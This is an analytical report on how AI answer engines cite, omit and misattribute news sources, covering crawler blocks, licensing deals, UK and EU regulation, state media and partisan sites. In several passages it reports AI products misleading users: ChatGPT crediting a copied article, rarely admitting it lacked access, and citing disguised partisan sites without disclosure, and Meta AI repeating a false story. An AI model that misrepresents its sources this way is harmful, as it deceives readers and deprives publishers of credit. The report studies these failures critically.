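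When the question named the outlet and also asked for citations, the share of answers naming it rose to between 74% (Grok) and 97% (Claude). Bridgman and Owen conclude that companies could make their products name sources and have chosen not to. They are probably right that companies could do this, but the comparison exaggerates how easy it is, because almost any reply to a question about the Toronto Star's reporting will mention the Star. A fairer test would ask the general question and add only a request for sources. The researchers ran that test too, but they emphasize the figures from the easier one.

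Two of the models named sources more often when asked the more explicit question, but did not link to them more often. Gemini linked to a Canadian news site in 69% of answers to each kind of question, and Claude's rate fell from 66% to 64%. A company that improves one kind of credit may therefore leave the other unchanged. Naming matters because only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*).

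The answers covered at least some of the original article's distinctive reporting in 54% of cases for ChatGPT and 81% for Gemini. Most gave only part of the story, and very few copied passages word for word. In a small check of the consumer products, Claude included facts from the Toronto Star's report on a canceled condo project but credited Toronto Life, a free site. The Star's article may not have been among Claude's sources, but if Toronto Life credited the Star, Claude could have done so too. Similarly, an engine that finds the Ohio investigation through another site should pass on any credit that site gives to the original.

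Bridgman and Owen also asked the models about 2,267 news stories with web search turned off. The models showed at least partial knowledge in 74% of answers about events from before the end of their training data, and 92% of those answers gave no source. A model that answers from memory usually has no record of which article a fact came from, so an engine has good reason to search whenever someone asks about the news, even if the model could answer correctly without searching.

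The Canadian audit mostly used the companies' cheaper models, through developer tools rather than the consumer products. Bridgman and Owen write that a pilot with stronger models found no significant differences, but in their methods section they report one significant result out of four, apparently for links to Canadian sites. So the 52% figure may not apply to stronger models. The figure also leaves out links to Reuters and the AP, which are sometimes the original source of a Canadian story.

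### Whether the cited page supports the claim

A link to the right outlet is still of little use if the page does not contain the claim. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a study from Washington University, found that nearly one in nine claims in AI Overviews were not supported by the cited pages. The sources were credible, so rating only the outlets would have missed the problem.

Oumi, an AI start-up, reported a figure that sounds much worse. It analyzed 4,326 Google searches for the New York Times and found that about half of AI Overviews contained facts that the cited sources did not support, according to Oumi's own summary. The two results may be compatible, because one counts claims and the other counts whole answers. Suppose an overview makes six claims and each has an 11% chance of lacking support. The chance that at least one of them lacks support is:

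1 − 0.89⁶ ≈ 0.50

This assumes that the claims are independent, but unsupported claims probably cluster in the same answers, which would lower the figure. The two studies also used different searches. Even so, a company could describe the same product as 89% supported or as unreliable half the time, so anyone publishing a rate should say what it counts.

Oumi also found that AI Overviews became more accurate but harder to verify when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%. Among the correct answers, the share that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. This may be because the newer model retains more information from training and relies less on the pages it links to.

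Google replied that the study had "serious holes" and that its test questions came from an OpenAI benchmark that contains errors, according to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*. Errors in the benchmark would affect the accuracy scores more than the finding about whether linked pages support the answers, because anyone can compare an answer with the linked page without the benchmark's answer key.

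An unsupported claim may still be true, but the reader cannot confirm it from the link. Journalists at Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, called such links "ceremonial citations" because they make an answer look researched without supporting it. Before showing an answer, a company's software could check each claim against the cited page and, if the page doesn't support the claim, find a better source or remove the claim. Singha Roy and colleagues' experiment with research reports suggests that this is feasible.

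Such a check would still pass an answer that repeats the Ohio utility's explanation and links to its press release, even if the explanation is false.

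## Blocked and licensed publishers: the BBC's absence from ChatGPT

Comparing an engine's answers with their sources will not reveal what is missing when a publisher keeps the engine out of its site. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a left-leaning British think tank, looked for such gaps in October and November 2025. It put 100 news queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google Search, and analyzed more than 2,500 links. Google showed an AI Overview for 61 of the queries. According to IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), the BBC, the UK's most popular news outlet, appeared in no answers from ChatGPT or Gemini, but in 52.5% of the AI Overviews and 36% of Perplexity's answers.

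The Guardian has a licensing deal with OpenAI, which pays to use its journalism, and it appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers. The Telegraph appeared in 4%, the Sun in 1% and the Daily Mail in none. Each product relied heavily on one outlet, as Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*, reported:

| Product | Answers citing the BBC | Most cited news outlet | That outlet's share of news links |
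|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0% | The Guardian | 27% |
| Gemini | 0% | The Guardian | 37% |
| Perplexity | 36% | BBC | 31% |
| AI Overviews | 52.5% | BBC | 41% |

IPPR called this a small-scale experiment, and some of the figures rest on few answers. The 52.5% represents 32 answers, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. IPPR's headline that ChatGPT draws more on GB News, a right-leaning broadcaster, than on the BBC depends on three answers. The absence of BBC citations is a more reliable finding, because if ChatGPT normally cited the BBC in even 5% of such answers, the chance of 100 in a row without a BBC citation would be less than 1%.

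An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the queries, so they may not resemble what people in Britain ask. The researchers counted links in the text of an answer but not those at the bottom. All four products have changed since then. The figures don't measure how much readers lost. The BBC's absence may have mattered little if the Guardian and Reuters had covered the same events, and it would matter most for stories that only the BBC had reported.

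OpenAI attributed the gap to the BBC. It said it respects the choice of publishers "like BBC News" that do not allow ChatGPT to use their content, according to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*.

### Blocks, deals and lawsuits

Publishers block crawlers with robots.txt, a file on their website that lists which software may collect which pages. The file works only if the crawler's owner obeys it. OpenAI uses separate crawlers for training its models, for search and for opening pages at a user's request. A newspaper can therefore withhold its work from training and still appear in ChatGPT's answers.

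The BBC also blocks Perplexity's crawler, yet Perplexity cited the BBC more than any other news outlet. The internet company Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around such blocks. Perplexity said that it respects robots.txt, Tobitt reported, but that it also works with other companies' crawlers and had changed its agreements to make them respect it too. The BBC had threatened to sue Perplexity in June 2025. Perplexity's readers saw more of the BBC than ChatGPT's did, but Perplexity deserves no credit for that if it got the pages against the BBC's wishes.

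A block does not stop other sites from copying an article. CJR's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024) describes an early test by the Tow Center, which asked ChatGPT to identify the source of 200 quotations from 20 publishers. One quotation came from a New York Times investigation about an endangered whale. The Times was suing OpenAI and had blocked all its crawlers. ChatGPT cited DMS Retail, a site that had copied the entire article without credit.

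Blocking makes this mistake harder to prevent, because software can't identify a copy by comparing it with an original it doesn't have. If the Ohio newspaper blocked OpenAI, ChatGPT could credit the newspaper's investigation to whoever rewrote it.

ChatGPT's answers also rarely indicated that it lacked access. Forty of the quotations came from publishers that had blocked its search crawler, but only seven answers in the whole test indicated that it could not answer accurately, and 153 were at least partly wrong. OpenAI called the test atypical and complained that the Tow Center had withheld its data.

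A licensing deal gives an AI company permission to use a publisher's work, and sometimes better access to it. The Guardian's deal covers short summaries and extracts, with credit. Licensing deals don't guarantee accuracy. The New York Post and The Atlantic had deals with OpenAI and allowed all its crawlers, but in the Tow Center's test ChatGPT often misidentified or misrepresented their articles too.

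A lawsuit may make a company more cautious, but it does not itself stop a crawler. In November 2024, Alex Mahadevan tested ChatGPT's new search feature for Poynter (2024), a US journalism nonprofit. ChatGPT replied that it could not provide excerpts from the South Florida Sun Sentinel because of "ongoing legal proceedings" with OpenAI. A model's explanation of its own limits is not reliable evidence, so the cause might have been a legal precaution or a crawler block.

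A company can reasonably avoid quoting text it is in a legal dispute over, but that doesn't justify hiding a link to a public article whose publisher still allows the search crawler.

### Why Google is harder to refuse

A publisher that refuses OpenAI gives up its place in ChatGPT. Refusing Google has harmed publishers more, because Google uses the pages its ordinary search crawler collects in AI Overviews. A newspaper that blocked this crawler would eventually disappear from Google's search results. It could forbid snippets instead, but its search listing would then have no description.

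PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* explains that Gemini is different because publishers can use a setting called Google-Extended to keep their pages out of its training and answers without affecting their place in search. This probably explains why the BBC was absent from Gemini but was the most cited news source in AI Overviews. The BBC's prominence in AI Overviews is therefore weak evidence that it wanted to appear there.

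In *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), the CMA, the UK's competition regulator, requires Google to let publishers withhold their pages from AI training and from "grounding", which means using retrieved pages to write or check an answer. These controls must cover AI features inside search and products outside it, such as Gemini. Google must also tell publishers how often their pages appear in its AI features and how often people click on them, although it can combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. It had until December 3, 2026 to meet most of the requirement's duties.

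Inside search, the grounding control must work for a section of a website and, from March 2027, for a single page. A newspaper could then withhold one investigation and leave the rest of its site available. According to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google objected that this would require constant recrawling but later accepted that it could build the control in nine months, and the CMA gave it that long.

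The rule has gaps. Google does not have to remove what its models have already learned from a page, and it may still use withheld articles it finds in open-source datasets. The rule protects publishers only in answers shown to people in the UK. The CMA also refused to require separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode, partly because more settings might confuse publishers.

Several publishers wanted Google to use a separate crawler for AI. Google called this an "extreme structural remedy", and the CMA concluded that better controls would achieve the same aim at lower cost. Separate crawlers would let a newspaper check its server records for visits by the AI crawler, but the newspaper would still have to trust Google not to use pages from the search crawler for AI. The CMA's choice therefore seems reasonable, as long as it inspects Google's systems itself.

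Google has chosen to offer an opt-out beyond the UK. It plans to make the control available worldwide, according to The Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026), a Reuters story, so the Ohio newspaper should be able to use it too. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* says that sites that opt out will receive no traffic from the company's AI features, and that the company will not use the choice to rank them elsewhere in search.

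A newspaper that opts out alone may still lose more than it gains. The AI Overview would remain at the top of the page, perhaps based on the utility's press release and another site's rewrite, with the newspaper's ordinary link below. IPPR reports that people are only about half as likely to click on news links when an overview is present. The newspaper would lose its citation in the overview without getting those readers back. If most newspapers opted out, Google's answers about local news would get worse, and Google would have more reason to pay.

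Publishers raised this problem with the CMA, which still expects the rule to strengthen their bargaining position. In January the regulator planned to wait 12 months before deciding whether to act on payment. By June, after Google had announced further AI changes to search, the CMA was prepared to decide sooner if necessary.

Google may also be able to make it harder for publishers to refuse. It has reportedly threatened to exclude them from its paid AI pilot deals if they opt out of AI Overviews (Tobitt, 2026, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*). If the deals pay for the use of articles in those overviews, the condition makes sense, since Google would have no reason to pay for articles it can't use. If they cover other products, Google would be using them to discourage publishers from opting out, a choice the CMA meant them to have.

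### The EU investigation

The European Commission is investigating the same problem but has not imposed a rule. In December 2025 it began examining whether Google had gained an unfair advantage by using publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them or letting them opt out, according to Fortune's *Google illegally scraped the web to fix its AI problems* (2025). Capital Brief's *EU probes Google over AI overviews, YouTube content use* reported that the Commission was also examining whether publishers could refuse without losing access to Google Search. This competition case is separate from the one that led to Google's fine for self-preferencing in July 2026.

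In a July questionnaire, with replies due by August 28, the Commission asked publishers whether they would use Google's opt-out and what would influence their decision. These are good questions, because a control that publishers can't afford to use would give them little choice. The Express Tribune reported that their answers could determine the outcome.

On October 29, five French publishing groups announced an EU complaint about Google's AI features, which launched in France on July 22. They say publishers depend on Google to reach readers but have no "effective control" over the use of their work (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). Their public statement contains no traffic figures, so outsiders cannot yet judge how much the launch has harmed them. Until the European Commission decides, publishers in the EU depend on an opt-out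 that Google designed. The Commission could fine Google up to 10% of its global revenue or require binding changes.

### Whether payment buys prominence

When ChatGPT's search feature launched in 2024, OpenAI's Adam Fry said its publishing partners "won't be automatically given higher priority in queries". The word "automatically" leaves room for other advantages. OpenAI later promised not to optimize answers for revenue. That would rule out the model favoring publishers for payment, but the promise doesn't cover the search system.

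Mahadevan's early test for Poynter gave some reason to suspect that ChatGPT favors publishers with OpenAI deals. Only 32 of the first 100 links it showed him came from sources without a deal. When he asked about Florida cities, it showed him the New York Post and People but not the largest local newspapers. However, the test used one person's questions from a single day, and Felix Simon of the Reuters Institute warned him against relying on such anecdotes.

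A much larger comparison appeared in August 2026. Press Ranger, which distributes press releases, and OtterlyAI, which sells software for monitoring AI search, matched 129.3 million citations on seven AI products against a list of confirmed licensing deals. Abu-Fadel reported that in June, news pages from publishers with OpenAI deals averaged 10.2 ChatGPT citations each, compared with 6.9 for pages from other publishers. Publishers whose only deal was with OpenAI had more than twice as many citations per page as unlicensed ones.

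Google and Perplexity showed no similar gap. AI Overviews cited publishers with Google deals slightly less than comparable publishers without them, and Perplexity cited the two groups about equally. So if payment increases prominence, it does not seem to do so on every answer engine.

The ChatGPT gap doesn't show that OpenAI favors its partners. OpenAI has mostly signed deals with well-known English-language publishers, which ChatGPT might have cited more anyway. The two companies did not publish how they chose the unlicensed publishers. If many of those publishers block OpenAI's crawler, the blocks, not the payments, would explain part of the gap. Both companies also sell services to people worried about their visibility.

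The measure is flawed because it averages only over pages with at least one citation. Suppose ChatGPT cites ten of a publisher's pages ten times each, and after a deal it also cites 90 more pages once each. Total citations rise from 100 to 190, but the average per cited page falls from 10 to 1.9. The measure could therefore hide a real benefit from a deal, as well as suggest one that doesn't exist.

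The Guardian's results suggest that payment alone does not explain its prominence. It appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers and 53% of Gemini's in IPPR's test, and a deal with OpenAI cannot explain the figure for Google's Gemini. The Guardian is free to read, and the BBC, its biggest free rival in Britain, was missing from both products. That absence may explain some of the Guardian's lead.

A stronger study would follow each publisher's citations before and after its deal began, and compare them with those of similar publishers that signed later. Many newspapers print the same news agency stories, such as AP's, so researchers could also check whether ChatGPT becomes more likely to link to one newspaper's copy after that newspaper signs a deal.

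Even a real increase would not prove that OpenAI had changed its ranking, because a deal can also give the model the full text of paywalled articles or let OpenAI show longer extracts without fear of a lawsuit. Simon would not be surprised if ChatGPT mostly linked to partners for that legal reason. Readers benefit from fuller access to good journalism, but not from a company ranking a weaker article higher because it has paid for it.

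### The newsroom comparison

Newsrooms have long separated advertising from editorial decisions. Under the Society of Professional Journalists' 2014 code, journalists should refuse advertisers favored treatment and label sponsored content prominently. The Ohio utility may therefore advertise in the newspaper, but not in exchange for a kinder story about its rates.

In a licensing deal, the money goes the other way, from the company that chooses the sources to the publisher. This is more like a newspaper's subscription to the AP. Editors use more AP stories once they have paid for them. Few readers would call this corrupt, because the newspaper credits the agency and still decides which stories to run.

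A licensing deal becomes more like advertising if it also covers how prominently the publisher appears. A publisher might accept a smaller fee in return for more links, in effect buying its place in the answers. The terms can also work against licensed publishers, because an AI company that pays for each citation could save money by citing someone else.

The newsroom solution to both problems would be to keep contract information from the software and people that rank sources. The search system needs information on whether it may use a page, but not on what the company pays for it. The UK's ranking rule will bar Google from considering contracts, and OpenAI could adopt the same standard voluntarily.

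### Three remedies

Disclosing deals is the easiest remedy. *AI's got news for you*, by the think tank IPPR, objects that AI companies make "invisible editorial choices" and calls for standard "nutrition labels" that show where answers come from and what shaped them. A company could publish a list of its deals and mark licensed sources in each answer. Few readers would look closely, but researchers could use the list to run the before-and-after study.

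Disclosure shows that a company has an interest, but not whether that interest changed the answer. Readers might also mistake a "licensed" mark for a sign of quality. They would learn more if the company also stated whether a deal affects access, the length of extracts or ranking, and let an outside auditor check this.

An engine could also tell readers when a major source is unavailable. ChatGPT's message about the Sun Sentinel shows that this is possible, though the notice should be based on the company's records instead of the model's guess. For a British news question, it might read, "BBC News does not allow ChatGPT to use its articles." This is accurate, doesn't blame either side, and lets readers know they can check the BBC directly.

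Thousands of sites block crawlers, so a complete list under every answer would be useless. A company also can't know what is in an article it hasn't read. It could limit notices to widely used national outlets on news questions and publishers that other retrieved pages credit with the original reporting. The Ohio newspaper would qualify in the second case if another site had mentioned its investigation. Without the second case, the notices would mostly name publishers that are already famous.

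The most ambitious remedy is collective licensing, in which many publishers negotiate together and an AI company pays for access to all of them. IPPR wants the UK government to help set up such agreements and to require fair payment. It worries that small and local publishers are less likely to get deals, and that they would lose out further if licensed sources became more prominent. The Ohio newspaper, for example, probably doesn't have the lawyers or the audience to interest OpenAI in a deal on its own.

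Someone would have to decide how to divide the money. Paying publishers by citation would reward shopping advice more than a months-long investigation into electricity rates, because 46.9% of citations to licensed publishers in the June comparison went to best-of lists, buying guides and product reviews. It would also encourage publishers to produce cheap pages for engines to cite. Paying for original reporting would be better for readers, but a body independent of the government and the AI companies would have to decide what counts as original. IPPR's proposed licensing taskforce, as Tobitt describes it, would at least be independent.

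A legal right to payment may not be enough either. Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen told the CMA that EU copyright law already lets publishers refuse use of their work or charge for it, but that Google's stronger bargaining position had undermined this right. They recommended mandatory licensing. In August 2026, soon after a ruling against Meta, a French press association asked France's competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*).

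Mandatory licensing could bring the BBC back into ChatGPT, but without a right to refuse, it would take away the control that the CMA has just given publishers. The BBC has good reasons to want that control, since its journalists have found serious errors in AI answers based on its work. A voluntary scheme open on equal terms to any publisher that does original reporting would be better. The Ohio newspaper could join without negotiating alone, and the BBC could stay out until it was satisfied with how ChatGPT used its reporting.

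## State media, party-linked sites and official pages as sources

Many newspapers block AI crawlers or charge for access, while governments, political groups and companies usually publish for free. These publishers have a stake in what they describe, and answer engines rely on them heavily. The best evidence concerns foreign state media, political sites that imitate local newspapers, and the official pages of councils and police forces.

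### Foreign state media

In May 2026 Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, launched a benchmark called NewsBench, which it describes in *Introducing NewsBench*. The company gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok 3,136 prompts about politics, foreign affairs, health care and other news topics, and collected 12,542 answers. AI judges graded the answers for accuracy, neutrality and the quality of their sources. Forum AI had first asked former cabinet officials, economists, journalists and others from both US parties what a good answer looks like, then adjusted the AI judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time.

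About 15% of the answers cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet, and the share was 35% for answers on foreign policy. ChatGPT (51%) and Grok (44%) had the highest rates on that topic, which implies an average of roughly 22% for Claude and Gemini. Most of the outlets Forum AI names are Chinese, such as Xinhua and the Global Times, but the chatbots also cited Russian outlets and, less often, Iranian ones.

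Some of these citations are easy to defend, such as Xinhua for what the Chinese government says about Taiwan. Claude cited the Global Times, a nationalist tabloid, on the United States' form of government, which is odd but probably harmless. ChatGPT cited the same paper on the Uighur genocide. Because the Chinese state is accused of that genocide, readers need to know who owns the paper.

Commercial sources were three times as common as state media. More than 45% of answers cited at least one, and Grok's rate was 74%. Forum AI's commercial category covers retailers, investment banks, consultancies and ratings agencies. Many of their pages are fine for a price or a market figure, but they are less suitable for contested political questions. When asked about liberals' views on gun regulation, Claude and Grok both cited Ammo.com, an online firearm retailer, while better answers used pollsters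 such as Pew and Gallup.

Forum AI's most quoted figure is that 90% of answers about the US midterm elections had a material flaw. An answer counted as flawed if it failed any one of the three checks, so the judges' own mistakes add up. Suppose they wrongly failed 14% of sound answers on each check, and the mistakes were independent. The share of perfect answers that would fail at least one check is:

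1 − 0.86³ ≈ 0.36

The judges presumably also passed some bad answers, so the real effect should be smaller, and it could not produce a 90% rate by itself. Still, the separate results are more useful than the total. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the election answers had a factual error, so about 60% of the failing answers failed only on political lean or sources.

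Good sources did not guarantee accurate answers. Claude had the best average score for source quality, yet 41% of its answers contained at least one factual error. ChatGPT cited state media in about half of its foreign policy answers but had errors in only 9% of its answers overall. In one case, Claude credited two quotations to Raúl Grijalva, a congressman who had died months earlier, although NPR, the US public radio network, had correctly attributed them to Adelita Grijalva. Part of the gap between the chatbots may come from length, because longer answers have more chances to include an error.

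### Whether state media mislead the chatbots

An answer engine can cite state media without presenting their claims as true. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports on an experiment that measured both. In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each. One question was neutral. The other assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots with web access answered all 30 questions, and NPR also ran the questions through four search engines.

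NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it challenged the claim at the start, analyzed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots did this about three-quarters of the time. NPR called an answer a complete failure if it did none of these things, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. By these measures, chatbots failed less often than search engines, and the AI summaries at the top of search pages failed more often than either. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, but Microsoft Bing's usually did not.

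The chatbots seem to have benefited from assessing what they read. Their better results did not come from avoiding state media, which they cited at about the same rate as the search engines returned it. When researchers asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media rather than audited data, which told the reader more than leaving out the petition would have.

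Google disagreed with the method, saying that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that such questions are rare and unrepresentative. The point about rarity is fair, because NPR's figures do not measure how often ordinary users meet these falsehoods. The point about context hardly applies to the complete failures, which by definition contained no accurate analysis. It applies better to the answers that NPR classed as muddled, although context can come too late to help. For example, Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally and credited it to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Meta AI did not warn that no official had confirmed the story until the sixth paragraph of its answer.

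The experiment may also have been easier for the chatbots than ordinary use. NewsGuard had written fact checks of all 15 stories, and if those or similar articles were online, the chatbots could find them. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable pages are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. All the questions were also in English, and in a separate NewsGuard audit, leading chatbots spread pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English.

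State-aligned sources appeared more often in answers where Claude failed than in answers where it succeeded. These sources may have misled Claude, but the pattern does not prove that they did. If only state media had covered a story, Claude would have found more state sources and also had more trouble debunking the story. Researchers could test whether the sources caused the failures by asking the same questions again with state-media pages removed from Claude's search results.

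State media can also influence an answer that cites none of them. *State media control influences large language models*, a study in *Nature*, compared Chinese state media with a public collection of web text of the kind companies use to train models. It concluded that state control of the media makes models' answers more favorable to the state, especially when people ask in that country's language. If a company stopped citing Xinhua, its model would still retain what it had learned from Xinhua's articles, and answers based on that training would have no link to alert readers to the source.

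### Which broadcasters count as state-controlled

Any count of state media depends on which outlets are classed as state media. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank with hawkish views on China, Iran and Russia, reported a much higher rate than Forum AI. For *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), FDD asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the tension over Taiwan, and ended each with "Cite your sources." It found what it calls state-aligned propaganda in 57% of the answers.

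Much of that figure depends on Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster, which had 228 citations. If all three models received every question, there were about 540 answers, so at most 42% of them cited Al Jazeera. The share that cited any other outlet on FDD's list could therefore be anywhere from 15% to 57%.

FDD classifies Al Jazeera as state-aligned because a former emir of Qatar founded it, members of the ruling family run it, the government provides most of its money, and the press in Qatar is not free. Wikipedia's editors rate Al Jazeera as generally reliable, though some consider it partisan on the Arab-Israeli conflict. Both judgments can be right, since FDD considered who controls the outlet and Wikipedia's editors mostly considered how accurate it is.

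FDD leaves the BBC off its list because the BBC, though publicly funded, has editorial freedom. A list based on funding alone would include both the BBC and Xinhua. The UK government sets the license fee, which provides most of the broadcaster's income, and ministers effectively choose the BBC's chair.

In April 2023, Twitter labeled NPR "US state-affiliated media", the description it used for Russian and Chinese state outlets. At the time, NPR received about 1% of its budget directly from the federal government, and Twitter's policy had named it as an example of an outlet that should not have the label. The company changed the wording to "government-funded" and also applied it to the BBC, which objected. NPR stopped posting on Twitter. Because Twitter had labeled two public broadcasters carelessly, users also lost accurate warnings about state propaganda when it removed all such labels later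 that month, including those on RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and Xinhua.

The better test is whether a government can decide what the outlet publishes. State Media Monitor, one of the databases NPR used to identify state media, classifies outlets by their funding, governance and editorial independence. Outsiders can also check whether an outlet regularly runs stories that embarrass the government that pays for it, as the BBC does and Xinhua does not.

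Al Jazeera is a harder case because its reporters have worked in places that few other newsrooms can reach, but it would be a poor sole source on Qatar's rulers or on Qatar's role as a mediator in Gaza. An answer engine should treat it as an interested source on those subjects and as a news outlet with a known perspective on most others. Likewise, the BBC is an interested source on the license fee.

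Classifications also need dates. Poland's public broadcaster, TVP, became largely a mouthpiece for the governing party after 2015, and a new government replaced its management in December 2023. A single classification for TVP would be wrong for one of those periods.

Models cannot yet identify state-aligned outlets unaided. When FDD gave several models its list of cited outlets and asked which were state-aligned, Claude missed Press TV, which the Iranian state owns, and added an outlet that was not on the list. FDD recommends that companies keep their own lists with help from regional experts. It considers state alignment easier to establish than bias, because ownership and press freedom are matters of record. That is true for Xinhua, but FDD had to make a judgment about Al Jazeera that other informed people reject.

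### Political sites that look like local news

Political groups in the United States run websites that look like local newspapers. Journalists call these sites "pink slime," after a cheap meat filler. Conservative groups were better known for this at first. NPR (2022) described a network of Illinois papers run by Dan Proft, a conservative talk show host who also ran a political action committee. The print editions that NPR examined did not clearly disclose their agenda. CJR (2024) reported that the tactic had spread across the political spectrum, and described a site that promoted Democratic candidates while its operators sought the legal status of a news organization.

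NewsGuard tested how chatbots handled partisan news sites before the 2026 midterms, and its analysts published the results in POLITICO Magazine on September 25. They asked seven chatbots election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 81 of the 168 answers (48.2%) cited at least one of the sites. Only one answer identified a site it cited as partisan. In 13 answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

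ChatGPT cited the sites in 17 of its 24 answers (70.8%), while Grok had the lowest rate, with 7 of 24 (29.2%). That difference is probably real, but with so few answers per chatbot, ChatGPT's lead over Copilot and Perplexity, with 13 each, could be chance. The analysts chose questions involving the sites, so the overall rate does not apply to election questions in general. The lack of disclosure is the stronger finding, because it concerns what the chatbots did once they cited a site.

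Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more often in the period, so the gap does not prove that the chatbots were biased toward them. The two shares add up to the total, which suggests that no answer cited sites from both sides. If so, readers who received one party's disguised message could not compare it with the other's in the same answer.

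An engine could often have found the missing information. In August the Juneau Independent, a local news site, reported that a group called American Independent Media was behind the Alaska Independent and that One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, was behind the Alaska Navigator. Both publications were covering Alaska's close Senate race. A single search for either publication's name might have found that report.

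Sometimes a site's owner is unknown. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes a test NPR ran less than two weeks before the election. NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, and ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon described itself as reporting on southwest Michigan, but it had published only 16 stories, all about McCann. Nine similar sites each promoted one other Democrat, and a security firm, VisionHeight, linked the ten to a wider group of 37. The party's House campaign committee denied involvement, and NPR could not find the operators.

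An engine can't label the owner in such a case, but it can still judge how the site behaves, since no local newspaper covers only one candidate. Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so software can apparently detect them or at least rank them low. Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher who studies online influence, told NPR that campaigns will naturally try to get their message into AI answers, but that posing as a news outlet is deception. If ChatGPT had cited McCann's own campaign website for the candidate's plans, readers would have known that the information came from the campaign.

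### The dispute over NewsGuard's ratings

AI companies can buy ratings of news sites from NewsGuard and other companies. NewsGuard scores sites out of 100 on nine criteria, including whether they correct errors and disclose their owners. It also sells a browser extension for $4.95 a month that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. NewsGuard therefore benefits when people worry about chatbots' sources. POLITICO published NewsGuard's audit without repeating the test.

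Conservative critics object to NewsGuard's ratings. The Star News Network's *Newsguard Wants to Empower AI Censorship* (2026) republished a Breitbart article that calls NewsGuard "pro-censorship" and accuses it of rating Chinese state media as more reliable than center-right American outlets. In a legal filing against the US government, NewsGuard (2026) replied to a similar charge of bias by pointing out that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC.

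A few pairs of outlets cannot show whether a rating system is fair, whichever side picks them. But the comparison with Chinese media exposes a weakness of single scores. An outlet can earn points for naming its owner and labeling its opinion pieces even though a government decides what it may report. Ratings should therefore list state control separately instead of including it in a total score.

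In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, demanded that NewsGuard hand over records about its ratings, methods and clients, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. The demand was part of an inquiry into whether the advertising industry had conspired to deprive some media of revenue. In April 2026 the FTC (2026) and a group of states took action against what the commission called collusion between the largest advertising agencies.

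The FTC also attached a condition to the merger of two advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic. The merged company may not use outside news ratings, according to *A First Amendment Win*, a critical account by the R Street Institute, a think tank. This restriction was not in the draft order. Newsmax, a conservative outlet with a low NewsGuard score, had asked the agency to make the order cover NewsGuard.

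NewsGuard sued in February 2026, arguing that the government was punishing it for its opinions. The FTC denied that its demand for records was retaliation but later withdrew the demand, as MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard* reported. In October NewsGuard asked a federal appeals court to block the merger condition, and the judges questioned its lawyer about what harm the FTC had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

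If using source ratings can complicate a merger, AI companies have a reason to avoid them or to use them secretly, though none of this shows whether the ratings are accurate. Companies would be less exposed if they relied on checkable facts from several places, such as who owns and funds a site, instead of one company's overall score. They could also show this evidence to an outlet that complained.

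### Official pages

*AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources* (Waugh, 2026), a Press Gazette report, covers a larger test. Searchable, the company that tracks brands in AI answers, put 20 questions about each of 100 UK towns and cities to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini, AI Mode and AI Overviews. The subjects included crime, planning, housing, roads, council decisions and local events. That makes 10,000 combinations, and Searchable counted 30,000 prompts, so it presumably ran each combination three times.

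ChatGPT used council or government sources for 81.3% of the questions and local news for 0.9%. Police websites appeared in 95.9% of answers about crime. But the article also reports that ChatGPT cited local newspapers 21.2% of the time on local queries, just ahead of national ones at 18.8%. The two figures for local news must count different things, and the article does not explain the difference, so the 0.9% should not be read as the local press's share of all ChatGPT's citations. Local papers also did badly in the ranking of news sources that ChatGPT cited most for these questions. Only one local title, Wales Online, was in the top 20, in 18th place.

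For many local questions, a council's website is the right source. Only the council decides when it will empty the bins on a street, so a newspaper's list of collection days is a copy that may be out of date. Planning applications, road closures and school term dates are similar.

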